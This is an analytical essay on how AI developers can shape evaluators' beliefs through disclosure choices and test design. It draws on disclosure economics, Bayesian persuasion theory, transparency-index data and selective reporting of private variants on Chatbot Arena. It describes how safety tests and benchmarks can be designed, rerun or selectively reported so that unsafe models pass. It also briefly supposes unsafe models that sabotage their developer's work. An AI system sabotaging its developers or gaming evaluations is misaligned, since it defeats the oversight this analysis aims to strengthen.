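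Cinema audiences make a similar mistake with real money at stake. Studios usually show films to critics before release but sometimes refuse, which the trade calls a cold opening. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) examined 1,414 films that opened widely in the United States from 2000 to 2009, 163 of which opened cold. Critics later ranked these films on average about 32 percentile points below the others.

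Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found in *To Review or Not to Review?* that cold opening, or releasing a film without first showing it to critics, was associated with 10 to 30 percent more domestic box office revenue than reviewed films of the same quality earned. If audiences had inferred low quality from the missing reviews, studios would have gained no such advantage. Fans of these films also tended to be disappointed, which suggests that they had expected better ones.

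Brown and colleagues don't claim that secrecy caused all of the extra revenue, since studios chose which films to release without showing them to critics first, and may have chosen the kinds that sell well without reviews. They note that a critically acclaimed film would probably not have earned more by keeping critics out. Still, a model of limited reasoning fitted the data better than one in which audiences drew the right inference from a missing review. In the first model, some moviegoers take a missing review for an accident and expect an average film, while others think one or more steps further.

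Studios seem to have learned faster than audiences. Among films with budget data, the share that opened cold, without advance screenings for critics, rose from about 6 percent in 2000–2005 to about 18 percent in 2006–2009. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios may have been learning to exploit the audience's limited reasoning.

Before an American law made nutrition labels compulsory for most foods, manufacturers could choose whether to print them, so the law revealed what some had been withholding. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after the change. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier ones did not, roughly as the unraveling argument predicts for the best products.

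Unraveling stopped before every dressing was labelled. Mathios found that the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content, and that the fattest lost a significant share of their sales once they had to carry a label. Labels were cheap and any manufacturer could find out how much fat its dressing contained, so cost and doubt about the evidence don't explain the missing labels well. A better explanation is that shoppers paid too little attention when a label was missing. The fall in sales doesn't prove this by itself, because even shoppers who correctly judged the average fat content of unlabelled dressings would have bought less of the fattest ones after learning which they were.

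### What AI developers leave blank

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic record of gaps in AI companies' documentation. Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on whether they had published each of 100 pieces of information. The scores cover the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, so they reflect practice about a year and a half ago.

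The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may come from a harder test. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions, kept only nine unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. Participation also fell, from fourteen companies submitting their own reports in 2024 to seven in 2025, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it did not.

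Developers published much more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong:

| Information about the model | Developers who published it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 |
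| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

If a model saw the test questions during training, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. A reader who doesn't know how much the training data overlapped with the test can't tell how much to discount the score.

Training data and computing power were among the topics in the index that developers disclosed least about. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the item-by-item record for OpenAI's o3, covers these topics in its first 29 questions. The entry for 24 of them is "Not disclosed", including the size of the training data, the number of processors and the name of the company that supplied them. The scorers found OpenAI's answers to four others too vague. OpenAI earned its one point on these questions for identifying its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it.

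The researchers also contacted ten other companies, none of which took part. Two never replied. Not all the reasons the others gave are public, but one company said it didn't regard itself as an AI developer and another said its team was too busy.

### Which explanation fits?

Developers know most of what they leave out about training. OpenAI knows who supplies its processors, and AI21 Labs had calculated its computing power the year before. For energy use, Wan and colleagues gave a point to any developer that explained what information it lacked and why. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google and OpenAI submitted reports but still earned no points on environmental impact.

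The risks of disclosure better explain why companies withhold this information. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies treat computing power as a competitive advantage. Developers revealed the least about computing power for the models that probably took the most of it to train, as one would expect if the most advanced companies have the most to lose.

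But disclosure harms some companies more than others, or some companies care less about the harm. IBM earned every point on training data, computing power and other resources, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the variation comes from the companies' own choices. Security is a doubtful excuse for not describing how a company protects its models from theft. Anthropic and Google cited security for other omissions, yet both published enough on this subject to earn the point.

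Doubt about whether the evidence exists fits the missing risk results better than the cost of disclosure does. Nine developers published no risk results at release, and a reader can't tell which of them had run tests. Readers also can't tell whether a company measured the overlap between its training data and the test questions. The company may have chosen not to measure it. Jin and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which sellers choose not to learn their product's quality so that nobody can later demand the result. Cost could still play a part, because a published risk result might help someone who sues the company.

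The index records what companies published, not what readers concluded from the gaps, so it can't show whether readers are too trusting. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. They may score higher because business customers are more suspicious of missing information than consumers, or because these companies have fewer secrets to protect.

Even a perfect record of who stayed silent might not separate the explanations. Return to quality between 0 and 1, and suppose the evaluator's estimate after silence is halfway between the naive reading, 1/2, and the correct inference. Developers then hide any quality below 1/3. Doubt and cost can produce exactly the same threshold:

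| Reason for silence | Evaluator's estimate after silence | True average of silent developers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence exists with probability 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Disclosure costs 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Evaluator is halfway to the naive reading | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Only the trusting evaluator is wrong on average. To detect the error, a researcher needs to know what readers believed and what the silent developers were hiding. The film studies came close to having both, since critics eventually reviewed the films and ticket sales indicated what audiences had expected. Nobody has comparable data on the results that AI companies withheld.

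A developer that withholds a result because competitors or attackers might use it should still be willing to show it to an evaluator who will keep it confidential. Anthropic did this when it gave METR the unredacted sabotage report. If a developer refuses to share the result even in confidence with an evaluator it has reason to trust, concern about competitors or attackers no longer explains the refusal, and the evaluator has more reason to suspect that the result is bad.

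## How much can an evaluator learn when the developer designs the test?

A developer can report every result honestly and still influence the evaluator by choosing the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this with a prosecutor and a judge, who both initially believe that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge receives a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor receives 1 for any conviction. He chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report the full outcome.

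The judge acquits everyone if the prosecutor investigates nothing, and convicts the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty if his investigation always finds the truth. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. It incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 percent of defendants, and half of those are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 percent even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

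In the disclosure models of the last two sections, the sender knew something and decided whether to reveal it. The prosecutor, by contrast, knows no more than the judge when he designs the investigation.

### Beliefs must average to the prior

Bayes' rule puts only one limit on the designer. The evaluator's posterior, averaged over all possible results, must equal its prior. If an evaluator expected a test, on average, to raise the probability it assigns to safety, it should have raised that probability already. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any set of posteriors with the right average, some test produces them. A developer can therefore choose the beliefs it wants the evaluator to hold, within this limit, and then design the test to match.

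In the release example, *v*(*p*) is the developer's payoff when the evaluator's probability of safety is *p*. It is 0 when *p* is below 3/4 and 1 from 3/4 upwards, so its graph is a single step. A test with two results leads to two possible beliefs, each corresponding to a point on this graph. The developer's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between the two points.

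The best payoff at every prior forms a curve called the concave closure of *v*, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below *v*. It looks like a string stretched tight over the graph. Here the string runs straight from 0 up to the edge of the step and then stays flat:

*V*(*p*) = 4*p*/3 for *p* below 3/4, and *V*(*p*) = 1 from 3/4 upwards.

At the prior of 1/2, *V* is 2/3. The developer should aim to leave the evaluator with a belief of either 0 or 3/4, the two ends of the sloping line. The evaluator must reach 3/4 with probability 2/3, because the average belief must equal the prior (2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/2).

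### The developer's best test

Bayes' rule, run backwards, gives the pass rates:

P(pass if safe) = (3/4 × 2/3) ÷ 1/2 = 1

P(pass if unsafe) = (1/4 × 2/3) ÷ 1/2 = 1/3.

This is the test from the first section, where one honest run raised the probability of safety to 3/4. The table compares it with other tests that every safe model passes.

| Unsafe models that pass | Probability of safety after a pass | Share of all models approved | Evaluator's average payoff |
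|---|---|---|---|
| None (perfect test) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/5 | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| 1/3 (developer's best) | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| All (worthless test) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

With the test that is best for the developer, a quarter of the approved models are unsafe. Half of all models are safe, and the evaluator gains 1 on each of them. A sixth of all models are unsafe but approved, and the evaluator loses 3 on each of those. The gains and losses cancel, so the evaluator does no better than if it had refused every model without a test, even though the developer hid nothing and said nothing false.

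The evaluator learns something from this test, since a model that fails is certainly unsafe, but it would have refused that model anyway. It approves a model that passes, but the probability that such a model is safe is 3/4, which leaves the evaluator indifferent between approving and refusing. Information has value to a decision-maker only if it sometimes leads to a decision she strictly prefers to the one she would have made without it, and this test never does. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the pattern is general, apart from some unusual cases. When the receiver (here, the evaluator) takes the action the sender (the developer) likes least, she is certain it is right, and when she remains unsure of the state, she is indifferent between two actions.

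Higher stakes make the test stricter but no more valuable to the evaluator. If approving an unsafe model were worth −99, the developer would have to cut the share of unsafe models that pass to 1 in 99. The evaluator would still gain nothing on average, because each mistake would lose it 99. An evaluator that could commit to a stricter standard than its own threshold would get a better test, but only if the developer believed the commitment.

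A trusted developer has no reason to offer an informative test. With a prior of 9/10, the evaluator approves without one and gets an average payoff of 0.6, compared with 0.9 if it had a perfect test.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender reports the result truthfully, but they show that the outcome is the same if the sender can conceal results, provided that it can't forge them and the receiver knows which test it ran. The receiver can then treat a missing result as unfavourable. Drug trial registers provide this knowledge by recording each trial's design before the first patient enrols. Without a similar record, a developer could also run the test several times in secret, which would make a pass even weaker evidence.

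### Pass marks and missing tasks

AI companies can set a test's pass mark, but they can't set its pass rates directly. Suppose safe models score anywhere from 40 to 100 on a safety test and unsafe models anywhere from 0 to 60, with every score in each range equally likely. A pass mark of 40 is best for the developer because it passes every safe model and a third of the unsafe ones. The evaluator would prefer a pass mark of 60, which no unsafe model reaches. With that mark, the evaluator would approve two thirds of the safe models, for an average payoff of 1/3.

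The evaluator can get the same 1/3 by asking for the score instead of the verdict. A score between 40 and 60 is equally likely from a safe model and an unsafe one, so it leaves the probability of safety at 1/2. The evaluator therefore refuses, regardless of which scores the developer counts as a pass.

A gap in coverage is harder to fix than a low pass mark. Suppose each unsafe model is dangerous in exactly one of three equally common ways: it helps with cyberattacks, it helps with biological weapons, or it sabotages its developer's work. A developer runs perfect tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons but none for sabotage. Every safe model passes, and so does the third of unsafe models that would commit sabotage. The pass rates are the same as with the low pass mark, but the detailed scores don't help because no test covered sabotage.

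These calculations assume that the evaluator knows how the developer influenced the test. Evaluators did not always know this about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI used to advertise its o3 model at the end of 2024. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), OpenAI had agreed with the company that built the benchmark to keep their partnership secret until o3's release, and had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. A reader who thought FrontierMath was unconnected to OpenAI would have had the wrong test design in mind.

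### When the evaluator gains

The evaluator gains nothing from the test that is best for the developer, because the developer knows exactly what the evaluator must believe to grant approval, and approval is all or nothing. If either condition changes, the evaluator can gain something from the test.

Suppose the evaluator can also grant a limited release, to a few vetted customers, which is worth 1/2 to the evaluator if the model is safe and −1/2 if it isn't. A full release is now the evaluator's best choice only when the probability of safety is at least 5/6. If a limited release is worth 1/2 to the developer, the developer's best test passes only a fifth of the unsafe models, so that a pass raises the probability of safety to 5/6. The evaluator's average payoff rises from 0 to 1/5. It never grants a limited release, but having the option leads it to require stronger evidence before a full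 release.

But if the developer earned 0.7 from a limited release, it would settle for that and offer no informative test, because aiming for full release yields only 0.6. Graded decisions help the evaluator only if the developer wouldn't settle for a lower grade.

When the evaluator can choose from a continuous range of decisions, the developer's preferred test depends on how its payoff changes with the evaluator's belief. The developer prefers a fully revealing test if each further increase in the evaluator's confidence is worth more than the last (a convex payoff), and no test if each is worth less (a concave payoff). Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a lobbyist who commissions a study for a politician. He chooses either a fully revealing study or no study, depending on how closely his aims follow the public interest, but never a slanted one. They note that this result fits poorly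 with the evidence that industry-funded studies favour the industry, and suggest that the intended readers may not be fully rational.

An evaluator can also gain by not revealing its threshold. Suppose the developer can't tell whether the evaluator is lenient and needs a 3/4 probability that the model is safe, or strict and needs 9/10. A test aimed at 9/10 passes one unsafe model in nine and satisfies either evaluator, so the developer wins approval 5/9 of the time. A test aimed at 3/4 wins approval 2/3 of the time from a lenient evaluator and never from a strict one. The developer therefore does better by aiming at 9/10 if it puts the chance that the evaluator is strict above 1/6. A lenient evaluator then gets an average payoff of 1/3, while a strict one still gets 0.

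Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, prove that a sender can achieve as much with a single test for everyone as by asking the receiver about its threshold and tailoring the evidence to the answer. Under a common assumption about how thresholds are distributed, they find that the sender's best test reveals the exact state when it is below a cutoff, and otherwise reveals only that it is above the cutoff. An evaluator facing such a test would learn exactly how bad the poor models were, but couldn't tell an adequate model from an excellent one.

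Any further evidence is useful to the evaluator after a pass that leaves the probability of safety at 3/4, so it can gain by running its own test, but a developer that expects the test can cancel the gain. Suppose the evaluator's test catches half of all unsafe models, independently of the developer's test, and never flags a safe one. If the developer didn't expect this, the evaluator's average payoff rises from 0 to 1/4. If the developer did expect it, the developer can relax its own test to pass two thirds of the unsafe models. The evaluator catches half of those, so a third of all unsafe models still get through and its payoff is 0 again. A test that the developer can foresee benefits the evaluator only if it catches more than two thirds of unsafe models by itself.

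### Rival test designers

Suppose an opponent who wants the release refused can also design tests. Each side can add any test to the other's, and the evaluator sees every result. The developer can then no longer rely on what was its best test. If passing that test leaves the evaluator with a 3/4 probability that the model is safe, the opponent can add a test that sometimes proves the model safe and otherwise lowers the probability to 0.74. The evaluator would then refuse about 96 percent of the models that had passed.

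The developer would respond with a more revealing test, and the two sides would stop adding tests only when the evaluator is certain. The opponent gains by adding a test when the evaluator's belief is at least 3/4 but below 1, and the developer gains by adding one when it is above 0 but below 3/4. The evaluator ends up knowing whether the model is safe and gets 1/2.

Whether competition reveals more information depends on what the rivals can test. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition can increase or reduce the information revealed. They identify the condition under which competing senders are sure to reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Roughly, each sender must be able to bring about any more informative outcome alone, whatever the others do. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), they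 find that more competition tends to produce more information when senders have a wide enough choice of tests. An outside critic with only public access to a model is far from meeting the 2017 paper's condition, since the developer can run tests that the critic can't.

Competition between sellers also helps. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that sellers competing for one buyer's business reveal more as their number grows, approaching full disclosure as that number goes to infinity. But only a few companies build the most capable models, so that market is far from this limit.

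In the laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021), two senders together revealed more than one did, and the receiver earned more. The two senders still did not reveal everything, and the second tended to match the first.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, which came close to having a rival design the tests. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards to make the tests possible. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in its tests for made-up facts, and resisted some attempts to bypass their safeguards less well than OpenAI's o3 did. However, the two companies had agreed to cooperate, and no release depended on the results because the models were already on sale.

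The exercise also shows how a test's origin can bias its results. For one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had developed to trick particular models into breaking their instructions. The Claude models did better than o3. OpenAI said this was to be expected because the conversations targeted its own models.

### Tests the developer can't predict

The discussion so far has assumed that the choice of test doesn't change the model, but developers also train their models with tests in mind. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) argues that a common benchmark can lead competing companies to invest in the same capabilities. An evaluator that publishes its tasks can therefore influence what developers build, even if no test questions leak into the training data.

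*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang et al., 2026) models evaluation as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer trains a model, and the evaluator then runs the test. The evaluator wants good performance across all tasks, weighted by how much each matters to society, but knows only some of the tasks. The developer wants a high score and may know of tasks that the evaluator doesn't.

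Their first theorem concerns a fixed, published set of tasks. If the set leaves anything out, there are always cases in which the developer's best response falls short of what society would want, because the developer has no reason to work on a task it knows won't be tested. As a remedy, they analyse scoring the model on one task drawn at random from a private collection. The developer then trains for the tasks it thinks might come up.

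How well this works depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues prove that

shortfall from the best possible model ≤ 4*B* × TV.

*B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs about what may be tested differ from what matters to society. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the developer gives sabotage tasks 5 percentage points too little weight and spreads the difference over the other tasks. TV is then 0.05, and the shortfall is at most 0.2. Since no shortfall can exceed *B*, the bound adds no information once TV reaches 1/4.

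The theorem implies that random private tests can make a developer work on a danger the evaluator has never heard of, but only if the developer thinks the evaluator might test for it. A developer that correctly believes the evaluator has no sabotage test can ignore sabotage, however secret the other tests are. An evaluator working inside the company might reveal which dangers it doesn't test for just by the questions it asks.

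Private tests also become less informative with use. A score on one random task is very noisy, so an evaluator will want to use more tasks, but the developer learns what to expect from each one it sees. In the case Truong and colleagues analyse, the bound on the shortfall becomes 4*Bm*/(*m* + *N*) after the developer has seen *m* of the *N* tasks. With 400 tasks and ten revealed per round, the bound stops guaranteeing anything after 13 rounds.

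To restore the incentive, the evaluator must keep correcting its coverage, for instance by adding tasks when users report failures that its tests missed. Truong and colleagues simulated this with an evaluator that knew 90 of 400 tasks based on a standard benchmark. The shortfall kept growing unless the evaluator made corrections, in which case it rose and then fell. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated rarely. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks operate this way by default. They also concede that developers' beliefs are hard to measure and that private tests are harder for the public to audit.

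*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, 51 customer groups and 13 benchmarks. It measured the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark best matched. When all the benchmarks switched from public to private tests, the gap shrank on ten and widened on three, those for instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gaps on these three widened in all ten runs in which language models made the companies' decisions.

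The clinical benchmark mainly measured medical knowledge, but its private version put more weight on general reasoning, which the simulated companies were better at. Scores rose, but customers were no better served. When the private tests weighted skills exactly as the public ones did, there was no stable pattern.

This result is more a warning about how evaluators build private tests than a finding about incentives. Dave and colleagues chose the skill weights themselves, and changing the set of benchmarks changed which gaps widened. In runs that replaced the language models with simple rules, at least 93 percent of the change came from rescoring the same abilities, and very little came from companies training differently. The simulation therefore barely tests Truong and colleagues' claim that secrecy broadens what developers work on.

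### Do developers design tests this precisely?

One objection to the persuasion model is that no company designs its tests this precisely. A developer who wanted a test to pass exactly a third of unsafe models would need to know pass rates that nobody can measure well. Optimising against a set of benchmarks can be hard too. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares training on a benchmark's datasets to bribing voters in an election, and finds that in the worst case no efficient method can identify the cheapest set of voters to bribe.

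Published scores also provide some evidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models using a single number for each model's ability. That number predicted scores well on most benchmarks, which limits how much companies could have tuned their models to particular ones. But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, which Ho and colleagues call weak evidence that companies optimise for different abilities. Google DeepMind, itself a developer, funded the work and employs two of its five authors. Most of the benchmarks measure capability, so the study provides little evidence about safety tests, where a company has different reasons to steer the result.

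Imprecision may even help the evaluator. If the developer aims for an unsafe pass rate of 1/3 and overshoots, an evaluator that knows the true rate refuses every model, so a cautious developer would aim lower. A rate of 1/5 would reduce the developer's approvals by only a tenth and raise the evaluator's payoff by 1/5.

Kamenica and Gentzkow reply that their model gives an upper bound on the sender's gain. They prove that no other form of communication gains the sender more, whatever promises the sender can or can't make. The release example shows why. A rational evaluator approves only groups of models of which at least three quarters are safe, and only half of all models are safe, so it can approve at most 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3 of them, and fewer if the developer designs the test poorly.

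The bound holds only if the evaluator interprets the evidence correctly. The naive evaluator in the first section assumed the best of five runs was the only run, and approved 93 percent of models.

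## What do hidden test runs do to the results that are shown?

An evaluator who suspects hidden runs can give a pass less weight because the developer may have hidden failures. A developer who expects this will choose a different test. Two recent papers analyze the consequences and seem to disagree. Arieli and Stewart find that a developer who can hide any of its runs may do as well as one who must report everything, while Dai and colleagues find that such a developer often does worse.

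### A stricter test, run more often

In Arieli and Stewart's model, limits on time, staff or money determine how many tests the developer can run, and only the developer knows that number. The developer designs the tests, sees every result and chooses which ones to show the evaluator. The evaluator sees the design behind each result it receives and knows the probability of each possible number of runs, but learns nothing about the runs the developer withholds.

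In their version of the release example, the developer gets exactly *k* runs with probability *r*(1 − *r*)ᵏ⁻¹, so it gets 1/*r* runs on average. If *r* is 1/2, half of all developers get one run, a quarter get two, an eighth get three, and so on.

Suppose the developer kept the test that is best for it when it must report everything, which passes every safe model and a third of unsafe ones. With *r* = 1/2, half of all unsafe models would pass at least once. A pass would then raise the probability of safety only to 2/3, and the evaluator would refuse. To win approval, the developer needs a stricter test, one that an unsafe model has only a 1/3 chance of ever passing, however many runs it gets. If an unsafe model passes each run with probability *q*, then

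P(no pass in any run if unsafe) = *r*(1 − *q*) ÷ [1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)].

Setting this to 2/3 gives *q* = *r*/(*r* + 2), which is 0.2 when *r* is 1/2.

| Average number of runs | Unsafe models that pass any one run | Probability of safety if the pass were the only run | Correct probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1/11 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
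| 10 | 1/21 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The stricter test exactly offsets the extra runs, so the developer still wins approval for two thirds of all models and the evaluator's average payoff is still 0. An impressive-looking test may therefore be a response to the evaluator's suspicion and leave the evaluator no better informed.

The probability of 0.75 is an average over developers with different numbers of runs. When *r* is 1/2, a model that passes has a 0.83 probability of being safe if its developer had only one run. A developer with five runs gets a pass for 67 percent of its unsafe models, so the probability falls to 0.60. The evaluator can't tell these developers apart and approves both, which favours the companies with the most capacity for testing. The evaluator also depends heavily on its estimate of *r*. If it believed *r* was 1/2 but every developer had five runs, its average payoff would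 be about −0.51.

Arieli and Stewart prove that the developer can match its full-commitment payoff under two conditions. The developer must always be able to run at least one test, and the evaluator must have some response, such as refusal, that the developer likes no better than any decision it would get under full commitment. The evaluator uses that response against any developer who shows an unexpected test. The result also holds if the developer sees each outcome before choosing its next test.

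In the release example, the result no longer holds if there is even a small chance that the developer can't test at all. The evaluator must still refuse silent developers, so it rejects safe models that nobody could test. If one developer in ten can't run a test, the share of models approved falls from 2/3 to 3/5.

Taking a shown result at face value doesn't always make the model look better than it is. In another of Arieli and Stewart's examples, the sender wants the receiver to lean towards the truth without becoming too sure of it. The sender uses one of three runs to learn the truth, then picks a result to show from the other two. A receiver who takes that result at face value would give one of the two states a probability of about 0.42, but the correct probability is 2/3.

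### Results that leave the developer wanting more

Dai and colleagues have the developer start with a public test, and the evaluator always sees its design and result. The developer can then run more tests in private and choose which results to show. Again, only the developer knows how many private tests it can run.

The main example has three decisions, which we can read as refusal, restricted release and full release, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the developer. The evaluator refuses if the probability of safety is below 1/3, grants a full release if it is above 2/3, and restricts the release in between. Suppose the prior probability of safety is 1/4. If the developer could not hide anything, its best test would pass every safe model and two thirds of the unsafe ones. A pass would raise the probability of safety to 1/3, just enough for a restricted release, and the developer's average payoff would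 be 1.5.

Now suppose that half of all developers can privately run a second, perfect test after a model passes the first, and show the result only if it proves the model safe. Such a developer gets a full release for a safe model and hopes to keep the restricted release for an unsafe one. But the evaluator knows that the models with only a first pass to show now include fewer safe ones. The probability that a model in this group is safe falls from 1/3 to 1/5, so the evaluator refuses them all, including those whose developers could not run a second test.

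Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the developer couldn't gain by proving any state that the belief leaves possible. In this example, a 1/3 probability of safety is not credible, because proof of safety would turn a restricted release into a full one. A probability of 0 is credible because it leaves only the unsafe state possible, and the developer gains nothing by proving that. Any probability of at least 2/3 is also credible, because the developer already has a full release.

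Their first theorem covers cases where the developer always prefers a more permissive decision and the evaluator becomes more permissive as the state improves. If the developer's best test under full commitment leads only to credible beliefs, the developer can get its full-commitment payoff whatever the evaluator believes about the number of hidden runs. If the test leads to even one belief that isn't credible, then for some evaluator beliefs about the number of runs, the developer gets less than that payoff in every equilibrium.

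Extra runs cause trouble only when the evaluator is unsure how many the developer can run. If the evaluator knows that the developer can run exactly five more tests, the developer can run five uninformative ones and hand over all five results, so the evaluator knows that nothing is hidden. Dai and colleagues also prove that when the evaluator is nearly certain of the number, some equilibrium gives the developer almost its full-commitment payoff.

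### Why the two papers differ

Both papers reach the same conclusion about the release example. The developer's best test leaves the evaluator with a probability of 0 or 3/4, and both values are credible because a developer that has approval has nothing more to gain. Hidden runs therefore need not make the developer worse off.

In the three-decision example, the difference comes from how the evaluator may respond to evidence it didn't expect. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem allows any response. The evaluator could refuse a developer who unexpectedly produced proof of safety, so the developer would have no reason to look for such proof. Dai and colleagues require the evaluator to rule out whatever the evidence rules out. Their assumption is more reasonable for hard evidence, since an evaluator who has checked a proof can hardly go on doubting it.

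Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement in an extension of their model. They then need a further condition to keep their result, and they show that this condition is equivalent to the credibility condition when the developer cares only about the decision. They note that the requirement makes no difference if every test leaves at least a little doubt about the state. Real tests of AI models leave such doubt, so neither version describes them exactly.

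### What the evaluator learns

Both theorems are about the developer's payoff. To see what happens to the evaluator in the three-decision example, suppose a restricted release is worth 2 to the evaluator if the model is safe and −1 if it isn't, and a full release is worth 3 or −3. These values produce the thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3. When the developer can't hide anything, the evaluator's average payoff is 0, because a pass leaves it indifferent between refusal and a restricted release.

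When half of all developers have a hidden second run, the developer's highest possible payoff is about 1.31, according to a formula in Dai and colleagues' paper. One way to reach this payoff is with a public test that passes only 5/12 of unsafe models. A developer with a second run then uses a test that passes every safe model and 2/5 of the remaining unsafe ones, and shows the result only if it is a pass. A model with two passes has a 2/3 probability of being safe and gets a full release, while a model with one pass has a 1/3 probability and gets a restricted release. The evaluator's average payoff is about 0.19, which is higher than when the developer had to report everything but lower than the 0.75 a perfect test would give.

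Hidden runs can help a rational evaluator by forcing the developer to offer stronger evidence, but this isn't guaranteed, because the same situation can have several equilibria. Dai and colleagues prove that if the evaluator puts no upper limit on the number of runs the developer might have, there is also an equilibrium in which the developer's public first test reveals everything. In that equilibrium, the evaluator treats any result short of proof as a sign that the developer has privately found the worst and hidden it, so the developer provides proof at once.

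What the evaluator learns therefore depends on what developers expect it to accept. In the release example, its average payoff is 0 in one equilibrium and 1/2 in another, under the same rules. Dai and colleagues report that the usual methods for choosing among equilibria don't determine which to expect, and that both kinds still exist when testing or disclosure has a small cost.

Economists studied hidden runs before these two papers. In Emeric Henry's 2009 model, the reader can work out how much research the sender has an incentive to do, and assumes that any results missing from that total are bad. The sender may then do extra research just to have enough results to show.

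In Felgenhauer and Schulte's (2014) model, which Dai and colleagues summarise, a sender privately runs one test after another, each at a cost, and then discloses a selection. The cost can discourage reruns. In the release example, a developer whose model fails a test that every safe model passes knows that the model is unsafe. Another run is worth its cost only if the chance of a false pass, multiplied by the value of approval, exceeds that cost. If a run cost 5 percent of the value of approval, no developer would repeat a test that passes only 4 percent of unsafe models. Automated tests usually cost a much smaller share of a release's value, so cost does little to discourage reruns.

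Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen compared the best results from a larger sample with the same number of results drawn at random. Either can be more informative, depending on how the results are distributed. In the five-run example at the start, selection made a pass almost worthless because an unsafe model passed so easily. Suppose instead that the test is hard enough that a safe model passes half the time and an unsafe one 1 percent of the time. The evaluator's average payoff is then about 0.24 from a single run and 0.41 from the best of five, provided that the evaluator knows there were five. The payoff rises because a safe model almost always passes at least once in five runs.

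### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of hidden test runs in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of chatbots. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies had tested many private variants of a model and published a score only for the one they chose to release.

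Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10 variants on the main ranking between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta then made one model public, and it ranked second.

Every score is partly luck, because it depends on which users happened to vote and what they asked. The highest of several scores is therefore too high on average, even if each score is unbiased. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

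Arena, as the site's operator is now called, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that picks its best score exploits that noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 equally good variants would score about two standard errors, or just over 20 points, above its true level.

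Arena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen themselves. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. More votes make each score more precise, which may explain why Arena's figure is lower than the 20 points calculated above.

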